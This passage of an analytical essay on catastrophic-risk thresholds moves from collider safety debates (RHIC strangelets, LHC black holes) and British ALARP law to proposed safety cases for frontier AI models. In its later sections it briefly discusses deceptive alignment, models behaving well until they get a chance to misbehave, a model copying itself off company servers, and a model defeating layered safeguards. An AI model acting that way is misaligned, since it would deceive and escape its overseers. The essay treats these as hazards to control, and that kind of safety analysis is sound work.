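- small lumps of it last long enough to come to rest in ordinary matter;
- its stable form has a negative charge;
- collisions between heavy nuclei can produce it.

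They considered every condition unlikely and knew of no plausible reason why the last two should hold. Strangelets would be cold and dense, whereas RHIC's collisions are extremely hot, so they likened making one there to producing an ice cube in a furnace. Even a model that deliberately overestimated production gave one typical dangerous strangelet in 10⁴⁶ collisions, and RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years.

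However, nobody could calculate the properties of strange matter reliably. Both groups therefore looked for evidence that depended less on theory.

### Evidence from the Moon and the stars

Cosmic rays are fast particles, including heavy nuclei such as iron, that travel through space. They have been causing collisions like RHIC's for billions of years, so if such collisions were dangerous, astronomers should see the damage.

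This argument works best for *vacuum decay*, a speculative process in which a violent collision pushes empty space into a lower-energy state. The change would then spread at the speed of light and destroy everything. Jaffe and colleagues update a 1983 calculation by Piet Hut and Martin Rees and count about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions between iron nuclei whose effects would have reached us by now. None of them destroyed us, so dividing RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions by 10⁴⁷ gives an upper limit of about 2 × 10⁻³⁶ on the chance of disaster.

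Strangelets are harder to rule out. The Moon has no atmosphere, so iron nuclei from space have hit iron in its rocks about 10²⁸ times. But these nuclei hit a stationary target, so any strangelet they produced would keep moving fast and probably break up in the lunar soil. RHIC's two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could emerge slowly enough to survive. Jaffe and colleagues allowed for this by counting only one lunar collision in a million, which leaves 10²². Dividing the number of RHIC collisions by 10²² gives an upper limit of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ on the probability that RHIC would produce a dangerous strangelet.

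That calculation uses iron at the energies of an older, weaker accelerator. RHIC collides gold at higher energies, and cosmic rays that heavy or that energetic are much rarer, so the Moon's survival gives no useful bound for gold collisions at RHIC's energies.

Dar and colleagues found a closer natural equivalent in deep space, where cosmic rays occasionally collide head-on with each other. A slow strangelet produced there would drift until a new star formed around it, then consume the star in an explosion like a supernova. If one collision in 10¹⁹ produced such a strangelet, about one star in a thousand would contain one. An average galaxy would then lose 2.5 stars every thousand years, on top of the five or so that explode as supernovae. Astronomers would have noticed this, so the probability per collision must be lower. Over ten years of running RHIC, this gives a bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸.

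The table converts these bounds into expected deaths for a world population of six billion.

| Evidence and assumption | Highest chance of catastrophe in ten years | Expected deaths at that chance |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, iron at lower energies | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Moon, gold at lower energies | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Moon, iron at RHIC's energies | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |
| Moon, gold at RHIC's energies | 1 | 6 billion |
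| Supernovae, Earth destroyed quickly | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |
| Supernovae, Earth destroyed slowly | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |

Jaffe and colleagues relied most on the first row, because they thought strangelets would form more easily at lower energies and that iron was heavy enough for a fair comparison. They also found a gap in the supernova argument. A strangelet might last long enough to start consuming the Earth but decay before it could become part of a star. They credited this point to correspondence with Kent and Walter Wagner, whose letter to the magazine had started the alarm. They considered such a strangelet highly contrived, but they admitted that no bound based purely on observation was fully satisfactory.

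### Kent's criticism

Kent's main objection was that even the supernova bound was not reassuring. A chance of 2 × 10⁻⁸, which he compared to an American's annual risk of being killed by a shark, comes to 120 expected deaths when multiplied by six billion people. If RHIC were certain to kill 120 members of the public, perhaps through radiation, no government would allow it to run. Since most people would consider a small chance of losing everyone at least as bad as the equivalent number of certain deaths, Kent argued that a risk this high would be unacceptable too.

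He also showed that the physicists had misinterpreted their own numbers. Dar and colleagues wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years, but their bound was 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, which over that period allows a high probability that the Earth is destroyed. In the first version of their review, Jaffe's group wrote that a bound of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". They also wrote that the supernova bound was 10⁸ times lower than safety required, but a bound 10⁸ times higher would have allowed for the Earth probably being destroyed within five years.

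Kent's deeper objection was to who had decided what risk was acceptable. The laboratory had chosen the experts, and they had judged the risk by their own standards without comparing it to any existing limit. For comparison, Kent used a British rule for nuclear waste, which he read as ruling out a risk above one in a million per year of killing about five people. Scaled up to the whole population, that rule implies a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year on the risk of killing everyone, two million times stricter than the bound from supernovae. He wanted society to agree on limits before anyone proposed an experiment, and he wanted people with no stake in the experiment to join the debate.

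In response, Álvaro De Rújula, who led a panel on the subject at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, told a magazine that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. Jaffe's group withdrew their reassuring descriptions of the bounds. In the revised review, they said they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable or to weigh probability against severity. They based their conclusion on physical theory, which in their view excluded a disaster "beyond any reasonable level of concern". According to Kent, the US government had authorised RHIC based partly on the review's first version, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again.

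Some people involved in the decision suggested instead that an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, roughly 10⁻⁹ a year. Kent rejected this, pointing out that everyone alive will almost certainly die within 120 years, but that would not excuse an industry that killed 10,000 people a year without their consent. He was more sympathetic to the argument that the benefits of science might justify a small risk, but a laboratory that relies on this argument has to admit that the risk exists.

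De Rújula's reply is weak, because multiplying a probability by the number of deaths is a standard way to compare risks. But the figure of 120 deaths is an upper bound, and Kent says that the true risk is exactly zero if current theory is right. He deliberately did not assess the theoretical arguments, and he had written earlier, in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent, 2000), that flaws in the bounds did not affect those arguments. His criticism refutes the claim that the supernova bound was enough on its own, but it does not show that RHIC was dangerous.

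### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

Jaffe and colleagues calculated that gravity in RHIC's collisions would reach at most 10⁻²² of the strength needed to form a black hole. However, *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that advances in string theory later undermined Wilczek's reasons for thinking that present-day accelerators could not make black holes. If space has tiny extra dimensions, gravity could be far stronger at short distances, so CERN's more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) might produce microscopic black holes.

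Physicists expected any black hole made in a collider to evaporate immediately through Hawking radiation, but nobody had observed this. Giddings and Mangano (2008) therefore asked what would happen if the theory were wrong, in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) divided the analysis into three arguments, with the second and third each mattering only if the one before it fails.

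There are two arguments that any black holes produced by the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) would be harmless. The first is that several physical theories predict they would evaporate rapidly. The second applies even if black holes do not evaporate. If they kept an electric charge, the Earth would have stopped and trapped any that cosmic rays produced, and the planet has survived. The LHC's black holes could therefore be dangerous only if they lost their charge quickly, and it is hard to devise a theory in which they do that without also evaporating.

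The third argument covers the case in which black holes are both stable and neutral. Giddings and Mangano calculated that if the extra dimensions matter only at distances below about 20 nanometres, a black hole would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet. If black holes could grow faster than that, those produced by cosmic rays would have become trapped in white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are extremely dense, and consumed them long ago. But astronomers can see very old stars of both kinds.

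*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) came to the same conclusion about stable black holes and added that data from RHIC had strengthened the case against strangelets. Giddings and Mangano did not publish a probability, but according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano mentioned one of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. If he was right, the risk would easily meet even Kent's strictest limit, but people make mistakes in far more than one in 10⁴⁰ arguments.

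### When the safety argument itself is wrong

Ord and colleagues turn that observation into a formula. A safety report can give only the probability of a catastrophe X if its argument is sound. To find the overall probability, a reader must also consider the possibility that the argument is flawed:

P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, or 10⁻⁹. Suppose also that one such argument in 1,000 has a serious flaw, and that if this one does, the chance of catastrophe is one in 10,000. The case where the argument is sound adds about 10⁻⁹ to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed adds 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷. The total is about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the claimed figure. In their example, Ord and colleagues use one in 1,000 for both the chance of a flaw and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw, which gives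 about one in a million.

The chance that an argument is flawed may be higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They count about 30 steps in the supernova argument, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance that the argument contains an error.

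An error of this kind occurred in 1954, when American scientists left a reaction involving lithium-7 out of their model of a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo. They expected the bomb to yield between four and eight megatons, but it yielded 15. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew.

The RHIC assessment also had a flaw. Jaffe's group took the Earth's survival as evidence that collisions are safe, but people would find themselves on a surviving planet even if collisions often destroyed planets. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom published this correction in 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years. They avoided the problem by using evidence about when planets formed, and their revised bound was still below 10⁻¹² a year. Kent's paper misstated one of the bounds by a factor of two, and he corrected the error 12 years later.

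The hardest number to estimate is the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues show why this number matters for the LHC. Suppose society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths from a world population of 6.5 billion, and only one in 10,000 arguments as good as the LHC's has a serious flaw. The risk is then acceptable only if the chance of disaster given a flaw is below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified such a low number, and they wanted further analysis before relying on the LHC's safety report.

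This part of their case is less convincing, because a flaw in a safety argument does not make the danger real. Even if every calculation about strangelets were wrong, a disaster would still require a form of matter that nobody has seen, with the right charge and lifetime. Someone might therefore put the chance far below 0.15%, but that is also a judgement, which they would have to state and defend to use the formula.

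Ord and colleagues anticipate the objection that their reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil will not end the world. They answer that without a plausible mechanism for harm, dropping the pencil is just as likely to be fatal as not dropping it, so the two risks cancel out. Colliders are different because physicists had described a specific way they could cause harm.

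A second, independent argument can reduce the risk considerably. If two arguments each have a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. In the first example, the extra risk then falls from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻¹⁰, well below the claimed 10⁻⁹. Giddings and Mangano's approach has this strength. However, Kent warns that theory and observation are rarely independent, because physicists need theory to work out what a surviving Moon implies. Ord and colleagues also recommend that one team try to assess the risk objectively while another tries to show that the danger is real, with each repeatedly criticising the other's work.

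### What AI developers lack

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the risks of AI with the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and argues that the lack of objective probabilities for AI is only a difference of degree. The engineers who warned against the launch had no large trials to rely on either. This is a fair point about numerical probabilities, but the physicists had two kinds of evidence that AI developers lack.

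The physicists had a well-tested theory. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller did not know how often nitrogen nuclei react, but they knew how hot electrons lose energy, so they could assume the worst about the reaction and still estimate whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. The theory was harder to apply to strangelets, which made this approach less reliable. AI developers are in a weaker position still, because no established theory predicts from a model's design and training what it will do in a new situation.

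Physicists assessing the colliders could also rely on a natural experiment, because cosmic rays had already produced similar collisions in enormous numbers. There is no such natural evidence for a frontier model before its release. Developers can study how earlier models behaved, but they release a new model largely because it can do things the earlier ones could not.

The chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed may also be higher for AI than for colliders. A strangelet disaster would require a new form of matter, whereas a model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen without any new physics. Suppose a developer claims a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, its argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and a flaw would mean a 1% chance of catastrophe. The overall chance is then about one in 10,000, and 99% of it comes from the possible flaw.

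## British safety law and its limits on risk

Kent used a British rule for nuclear waste to judge whether RHIC was safe enough, because the physicists had no limit of their own. Many British industries have worked under such limits for decades. The law requires employers to reduce the risks they create "so far as is reasonably practicable", which engineers usually call reducing risk to "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Regulators also set numerical limits above which they normally reject a risk whatever its benefits. Feakins and colleagues think ALARP eases the problem of infinite severity, but the rule was designed for accidents in mines and factories.

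### The Edwards case

The usual test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal decision. A miner named Edwards died when the supports of an underground roadway gave way, and his widow sued. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every such road secure. CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017) explains that an owner who failed to do so was liable unless it could prove that preventing the failure had not been reasonably practicable.

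The Coal Board argued that it could not afford to shore up every roadway in all its mines. According to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2010), a post on a safety-law blog, the decisive point in the case was that only some roadways needed shoring up. The Board therefore had to find out which ones were dangerous before it could argue that the work would cost too much.

Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible", so the law does not demand every possible precaution. He described the test as a pair of scales on which the owner weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner may refuse a precaution only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. A precaution is therefore still compulsory if the sacrifice only slightly outweighs the risk.

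### How an operator applies the test

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses Britain's nuclear sites, explains the test to its inspectors in *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*. The test rests on two basic questions: what more could the operator do to reduce the risk, and why shouldn't it do so? The answers are mainly reasoned arguments, supported by numbers. For a familiar hazard, an operator can usually point to *relevant good practice*, meaning controls that regulators already accept in similar circumstances. For a new kind of hazard, good practice is only a starting point, and ONR expects the operator to compare a range of options, beginning with the safest.

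Some operators also compare costs and benefits in money. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive's explanation of how it regulates workplace risks, values preventing one death at about £1 million. Prices have roughly doubled since then, so that would be about £2 million today.

No court has said how large a disproportion must be to count as gross. At the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested that to protect workers, an operator should spend up to three times the value of the benefit. For the public, he suggested a factor of about two when the risk is low and around ten when it is higher.

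Suppose a chemical plant has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people, and a new valve would halve that chance for 25 years. The valve would prevent 0.025 expected deaths, a benefit worth £50,000 at £2 million per death. With a disproportion factor of two, the operator must fit the valve if it costs less than £100,000. With a factor of ten, the limit rises to £500,000, so a £300,000 valve would be required only under the higher factor.

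A nuclear operator may count the profit it loses while installing a safeguard as part of the safeguard's cost, so under the same rules an AI developer could count the profit it loses by delaying a release. But the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) does not let an operator argue that it cannot afford a safeguard, and every company has to meet the same standard.

An operator also has to leave out risks it does not control. HSE gives the example of a railway that raises its fares to pay for safety improvements. Some passengers might then switch to cars, which are more dangerous. The railway does not have to consider this, although the government might. By the same reasoning, a developer could not justify skipping a safeguard by saying that a less careful competitor would otherwise win its customers. ONR can consider risks beyond an operator's business when it makes a regulatory decision, but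 it does not believe it has the legal authority to weigh national interests such as defence or maintaining the electricity supply.

### Three regions of risk

HSE sorts risks into three regions, using a framework it first developed for nuclear power stations. An *unacceptable* risk is too high whatever its benefits, except in unusual circumstances. A *tolerable* risk is one that society will live with in return for some benefit, provided that the operator keeps it ALARP. A *broadly acceptable* risk is so low that regulators rarely ask for more. HSE's boundaries for one person's chance of being killed in a year are:

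| Region | Workers | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 |
| Tolerable if ALARP | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million |

For comparison, HSE put the average yearly chance of dying in a British road accident at one in 16,800, and of being killed by lightning at one in 18.7 million. The upper limits rarely constrain anyone. In 1999–2000, a construction worker's chance of being killed at work was one in 21,438, far below the limit of one in 1,000. HSE calls its limits guidelines and does not want people to apply them rigidly.

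The duty to reduce risk applies in all three regions. ONR points out that an operator can do everything reasonably practicable and still be left with an unacceptable risk. It does not accept cost-benefit analysis as a justification for risks in the unacceptable region. So a risk owner who can show that further safeguards would be grossly disproportionate has met the legal duty, but has not shown that the risk is tolerable.

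The upper limit is not absolute. ONR is revising its main guidance for inspectors, *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2020). Its draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), would let an old plant above the limit keep running if its operator has no reasonably practicable way to reduce the risk in the short term and has a clear plan to do so later. Otherwise, inspectors should consider shutting it down. Consultation closed in September 2026, and ONR expects to publish the final version in December, according to its *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

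### Accidents that kill many people

Limits on individual risk work badly for a disaster that would kill everyone. If the chance of extinction is one in a million per year, each person's annual chance of dying from it is also one in a million, which is on the edge of the broadly acceptable region. But across eight billion people, that is 8,000 expected deaths a year.

HSE recognised this problem on a smaller scale, noting that an activity might pose little risk to any one person while the total risk across the population was more than society would accept. It therefore proposed a separate limit for a single major industrial site or activity, under which an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than one in 5,000 a year.

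This number came from a political decision about one place, Canvey Island on the Thames. HSE studied the chemical and fuel installations there, and Parliament discussed the results. After the operators made improvements, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. HSE warned that the resulting limit might not suit other dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

ONR uses stricter figures for nuclear sites. In ONR's draft, the total risk of radiation accidents that eventually kill 100 or more people is unacceptable above one in 100,000 a year. Below one in 10 million a year, inspectors should not seek further improvements. ONR proposes to rename this lower figure from "basic safety objective" to "regulatory focus level" so that operators do not mistake it for a target. The changes listed in the consultation paper (ONR, 2026) include several radiation-dose values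 but not the figures for 100 deaths.

### Extending the limits to extinction

Neither regulator has published a limit for human extinction. One way to extend the existing limits is to keep the expected number of deaths constant, so that an accident that kills twice as many people must be half as likely. HSE's limit allows an accident that kills 50 people once in 5,000 years, or 0.01 expected deaths a year. Dividing 0.01 by the world's population of eight billion gives a yearly probability of 1.25 × 10⁻¹², or one in 800 billion. The table includes the same calculation for ONR's figures. The figures in its last column are extrapolations and have no official standing.

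| Existing limit | Yearly frequency | Expected deaths a year | Equivalent yearly chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE, 50 or more deaths, intolerable above | 1 in 5,000 | 0.01 | 1.25 × 10⁻¹² |
| ONR, 100 or more deaths, unacceptable above | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | 1.25 × 10⁻¹³ |
| ONR, 100 or more deaths, no further improvements sought below | 1 in 10 million | 0.00001 | 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The last figure is close to the 10⁻¹⁵ a year that Kent derived from the rule for nuclear waste. Even the least strict limit in the table is about 800 times lower than the risk of extinction by asteroid cited in the argument over RHIC.

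The calculation assumes that only the expected number of deaths matters. Someone who thinks one accident that kills 1,000 people is worse than 1,000 accidents that kill one person each would want a stricter limit. So would someone who counts future generations, and HSE gives extra weight to hazards that could affect them. But ministers accepted the risk at Canvey Island for the benefits of a few chemical and fuel plants, so they might accept a higher risk from a technology they expected to cure diseases. The British government has no obvious authority to decide what risk of extinction people in other countries should tolerate.

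No AI developer could currently show that its model met these limits. Suppose one in 1,000 safety arguments has a serious flaw, as in the example from Ord and colleagues. Meeting the limit of 1.25 × 10⁻¹² would then require the chance of extinction given a flaw to be less than about one in 800 million. Developers have no evidence to support such a number, so a regulator who enforced the limit would in effect ban any model that could plausibly cause extinction.

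### Whether ALARP solves the problem of infinite severity

If extinction is infinitely bad, a risk owner never reaches the stopping point that Feakins and colleagues see in ALARP, because no cost is grossly disproportionate to an infinite benefit. Asquith's distinction between what is reasonably practicable and what is physically possible also disappears, so the developer would have to take every possible precaution, however expensive. A developer can always delay a release for another month of testing, so if each month reduced the probability of extinction at all, it could never deploy the model. The risk owner therefore has to choose a finite severity before applying the test.

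Suppose the developer counts only the eight billion people now alive and values each life at £2 million. Extinction would then be a loss of £16 quadrillion, and a safeguard that reduces the chance of extinction over the coming year by one in a million would be worth £16 billion. With a disproportion factor of ten, the developer must adopt the safeguard if it costs less than £160 billion; with a factor of two, the threshold is £32 billion. Spending either sum could bankrupt a developer, but that would not be a legal excuse for omitting the safeguard.

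For smaller sums, the result depends on probabilities that nobody can measure. If a month's delay would cost a developer £1 billion in profit, a factor of ten requires the delay whenever it would reduce the chance of extinction by more than one in 160 million. If two engineers disagreed about whether another month of testing would achieve that, no experiment could settle the question.

Counting future generations could make the rule unworkable again, even with a finite severity. If Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives count in full, the £160 billion threshold rises to about £200 quadrillion, far more than the world produces in a year. No safeguard that anyone could build would be too expensive, so the developer could never stop adding safeguards.

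HSE's accounting conventions would avoid this result. In 2001 it discounted future benefits by 6% a year but increased the value of safety by 4% a year, because people pay more for safety as they get richer. A life therefore counted for about 2% less with each year of delay. At that rate, 10¹⁶ lives spread over a billion years count as about 500 million present ones, and the threshold rises only from £160 billion to about £170 billion. But HSE warned that these conventions might need to be re-examined for effects far in the future, and ONR expects operators to protect future generations as effectively as the present one.

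The limit on tolerable risk raises a second difficulty. A safeguard can reduce the yearly chance of extinction by one in a million only if the chance without it is at least one in a million. A chance of one in a million is 800,000 times the limit extended from HSE's figure, so the developer could not deploy the model without the safeguard, however much the safeguard cost.

Once the risk is below the extended limit, ALARP requires very little. At most 0.01 expected deaths a year remain, valued at £20,000. Even if the developer had to spend ten times that value on further safeguards, it would never have to spend more than £200,000 a year. So if the extended limit is right, the limit itself provides nearly all the reduction in extinction risk, and ALARP adds almost nothing. ALARP would matter more if a regulator set a much higher limit, but someone would first have to defend that limit. In both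 cases the regulator has to judge how bad extinction is before ALARP can help.

### Hazards that nobody can quantify

When a hazard's probability is too uncertain to estimate, HSE applies the *precautionary principle*, the idea that scientific uncertainty is no reason to put off preventing serious harm. The more uncertain the probability, the more HSE concentrates on the consequences, and in the extreme case it assumes that the harmful event will happen. For example, it would treat a chemical that might cause cancer as one that does, and impose very strict controls.

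The procedure applies only if there is good reason to believe that serious harm might occur. The reason can be a resemblance to a known danger or a sound theoretical explanation of how the harm might occur. This requirement would exclude the stranger in Pascal's mugging, who offers no believable mechanism. A pandemic caused with a model's help would meet it fairly easily, since natural pandemics have killed millions of people. The case for loss of control depends more on theory, so experts would have to decide whether the explanation was sound.

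If the danger did qualify, a regulator following HSE's assumption would have to assume that the model would cause extinction, and so would never approve it. HSE therefore allows assessors to work with credible scenarios, from the most likely bad outcome to the worst possible one, and the result of the assessment depends on which scenario they choose.

HSE also wrote that society regards some risks as unacceptable because the consequences are "too extreme, however small the likelihood". This test depends only on severity, the reverse of a limit on probability alone. HSE did not say which consequences it meant, though extinction is an obvious candidate. Its examples of banned activities involve much less extreme harm, and include making 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that is very hard to contain, and employing young people in lead smelting.

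Under ONR's draft, the operator should show *practical elimination* of the worst nuclear accidents. This means that a sequence of events leading to a large release of radioactive material is either physically impossible or, because of safety measures, extremely unlikely "with a high degree of confidence". A low calculated frequency is not enough to show that a sequence is extremely unlikely. The operator also needs several layers of protection, independent of each other where possible, so that one can fail without causing a disaster.

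Konopinski, Marvin and Teller attempted something close to the first option when they argued that a bomb could not ignite the air. An AI developer would probably have to use the second. It could build several layers of protection, but showing that they were independent would be harder, because a model that could defeat one safeguard might use the same abilities to defeat the others.

### Who weighs the risk against the cost

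ALARP still has an advantage over a fixed limit, because it requires a company to keep looking for further ways to reduce risk as new techniques appear. The company can do much of this without exact probabilities. A developer that cannot say whether its model has a one-in-1,000 or a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction can still list the available safeguards and explain why it rejected some of them. Outsiders can then check whether it overlooked a cheap safeguard.

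The main weakness is that the company itself weighs the cost of a safeguard against the risk. It receives the profits, while most of the people who might die receive little or nothing. It also knows its costs better than any regulator, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation warns inspectors to check that operators have not inflated them. For example, an operator that can fit a safeguard during a planned shutdown should count only the days the work adds to the shutdown.

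A company can benefit even when it accounts for its costs honestly. Lost profit counts as a sacrifice, so a month's delay costs more for a highly profitable model than for an unprofitable one. The profitable model's developer can therefore reject the delay more easily, even though the people at risk are no safer.

Nuclear regulation partly corrects for this. An operator needs a licence and an adequate safety case, inspectors examine its reasoning, and a court may make the final decision. But inspectors have limited time, and under the draft principles they would leave an operator alone once its risk was credibly below the regulatory focus level, though the operator would still have a legal duty to look for further reductions.

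The government also wants regulators to apply the rule more efficiently. In February 2026 it issued nine principles for applying ALARP in the nuclear industry, as Britain prepared for a large nuclear expansion. ONR welcomed the principles in *Government, regulators and industry unite on new efficient regulatory principles* (2026). A government panel is reviewing how much nuclear risk is tolerable, and ONR intends to update its limits after the panel reports.

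The courts worked out what "reasonably practicable" means by examining past accidents. Edwards's widow could challenge the Coal Board's reasoning, and other mine owners could learn from the judgment. Nobody could bring such a case after human extinction, so an independent body would have to test a developer's reasoning before the developer deployed the model.

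## The safety case proposed for frontier AI models

An independent body can test a developer's reasoning before deployment only if the developer has written it down. Since 2024, researchers have proposed that AI developers do this in a safety case, which is an argument, based on the results of a risk assessment, for releasing a particular model.

### The proposals of 2024

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) asked developers to show that their AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe during a *deployment window*, the period in which the systems will be in use. The probability must be below an acceptable threshold, such as 0.1%. They used "catastrophe" to mean large-scale devastation, such as "billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths". Extending the window requires a new assessment.

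The developer builds the case in six steps. It first describes everything it will deploy, including the people and software that oversee the models. Second, it replaces the broad goal of "no catastrophe" with specific outcomes it must rule out, such as a copy of the model leaving the company's servers. Third, it justifies its assumptions about the setting, for example that customers who can retrain the model will obey the terms of service. Fourth, it divides the system into parts. Fifth, it argues that each part is unlikely to cause any of these outcomes on its own. Finally, it argues that the parts are also unlikely to cause them by acting together.

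The developer can defend each part with any of four kinds of argument. It can argue that the model could not cause a catastrophe even without restrictions (*inability*), that restrictions would prevent the model from causing one (*control*), or that the model could cause one but reliably behaves as intended (*trustworthiness*). It can also rely on the judgement of other AI systems that have earned trust (*deference*). Clymer and colleagues expected developers to use these arguments in this order as models became more powerful.

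For an inability argument, a *red team*, a group playing the attacker, works out how a user or the model itself might cause a disaster. It then designs smaller tasks that those plans would require. The developer trains the model specifically to do these tasks, and if the model still fails, it presumably could not carry out the plans. The argument's weak point is that the red team has to be nearly as inventive as the model's future users, including those who connect it to software that doesn't exist yet.

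Trustworthiness is harder to establish. Some inputs that trigger dangerous behaviour may be rare enough for testers to miss but common enough for millions of users to find. A model might also behave well only until it has a good opportunity to misbehave. Clymer and colleagues thought that ruling this out would probably take fundamental research advances.

Later the same year, Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case for a hypothetical model and used a much stricter limit. They counted the risk as unacceptable if the model had at least a one-in-10-million chance per year of causing an event that killed 1,000 or more people.

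| | Clymer and colleagues | Buhl and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Example limit | 1 in 1,000 per deployment window | 1 in 10 million per year |
| Expected deaths at the limit, if 1,000 people die | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Expected deaths at the limit, if everyone dies | 8 million | 800 |

Both limits were illustrations, but over a one-year deployment window they differ by a factor of 10,000. Neither definition of harm has an upper bound, so both have the same flaw as the catastrophic column in a risk matrix. Even the stricter limit, applied to extinction, is 80,000 times the one extended from HSE's figure for major accidents. Clymer and colleagues recommended lower limits for worse harms, so they would presumably reject 0.1% for extinction, but a regulator would still have to decide how much lower the limit should be. Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to avoid the problem by using capability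 thresholds or a general claim that the risk is acceptable, and later ones to use direct measures of risk.

Clymer and colleagues attribute a catastrophe to a developer's AI systems only if it would have been unlikely without them. If an attacker could have got the same help from a competitor's model, the developer could argue that its own model did not cause the attack. If every developer argued this way, none of their safety cases would cover the attack.

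### Safety through the whole life of a model

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced models, published *Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety* by Benjamin Hilton and three colleagues. According to Feakins and colleagues, Hilton's group added steps that developers can take before a model is finished, and linked the safety case to the underlying risk assessment. The group also listed unsolved problems, such as what the top claim of a safety case should be, and proposed a separate case for each of several stages, including *pretraining*, the first stage of training, when a model learns from large amounts of text.

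Feakins and colleagues, who study safety engineering and law at the University of York, think that all these proposals rely too heavily on tests at the time of release. In their view, developers usually argue that a frontier model is safe because they looked for dangerous behaviour and did not find any. They write that no other safety-critical industry would accept a case based on release tests alone. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design to prevent physical harm, and tests, such as checking what a bird strike does to a propeller, are only one part of the argument for its safety.

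This criticism fits Clymer's group, who said they were focusing on deployment decisions. It is less fair to Buhl and colleagues, who advised developers to sketch the argument while designing the system and use the sketch to find gaps. They also advised developers to keep checking the safety case against experience after release. For instance, if the case assumed that the model refuses a certain share of harmful requests, the developer would track the share it actually refuses. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this advice but consider it brief.

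Feakins and colleagues also object to a separate pretraining case, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at the next. However, a developer must decide whether to train a model before it can know how the finished model will behave, so it needs some argument at that point. Their other criticism of Hilton's group, about safety culture, is more persuasive. Hilton's group implied that a company's safety culture matters only in arguments about less capable models. Feakins and colleagues think it matters more for highly capable ones, because outsiders and even the developer understand those models poorly.

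### An example in Goal Structuring Notation

Engineers often draw a safety case in *Goal Structuring Notation* (GSN), a kind of flow chart. A rectangle contains a goal, a claim the developer has to support. A parallelogram contains a strategy, which explains how smaller goals support a larger one. The solutions at the bottom are references to test results or other data. The notation is well established, and evidence from 2014 suggests that three-quarters of British military aircraft had safety cases written in it.

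Feakins and colleagues use GSN to build a template that a developer could fill in. The top goal is that the AI system "does not lead to" catastrophic impact in its operational context. Notes beside the goal define its terms. Catastrophic impact might mean large-scale, irreversible physical damage from malicious use, or widespread loss of control. The context might be a public service or part of a critical transport system.

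The strategy is to address each hazardous event in turn, and the template covers two. One is *deceptive alignment*, in which a model appears to share its developer's aims while pursuing different ones. The other is the model giving users material relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developer also has to state how confident it is that the list of events is complete.

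Below the top goal, the developer claims that each hazardous event is "sufficiently controlled". It divides each claim into three more, about controls during development, at deployment and after deployment. The next level down contains nine specific claims. The letter X marks the results the developer would supply.

| Hazardous event | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive alignment | Training made the model's stated reasoning more faithful | X% increase in faithfulness |
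| Deceptive alignment | Researchers examined the model's internal workings to learn when it recognises a test | Signs of awareness in under X% of examples |
| Deceptive alignment | Oversight by another model limited deceptive behaviour | X% reduction in the risk |
| Deceptive alignment | Monitoring after release detects unfaithful reasoning | X% accuracy compared with human reviewers |
| Weapons material | Steps before training limit what the model can produce | X% fewer harmful outputs than earlier models, after filtering the training data |
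| Weapons material | Later training limits the use of what the model did learn | X% reduction in output |
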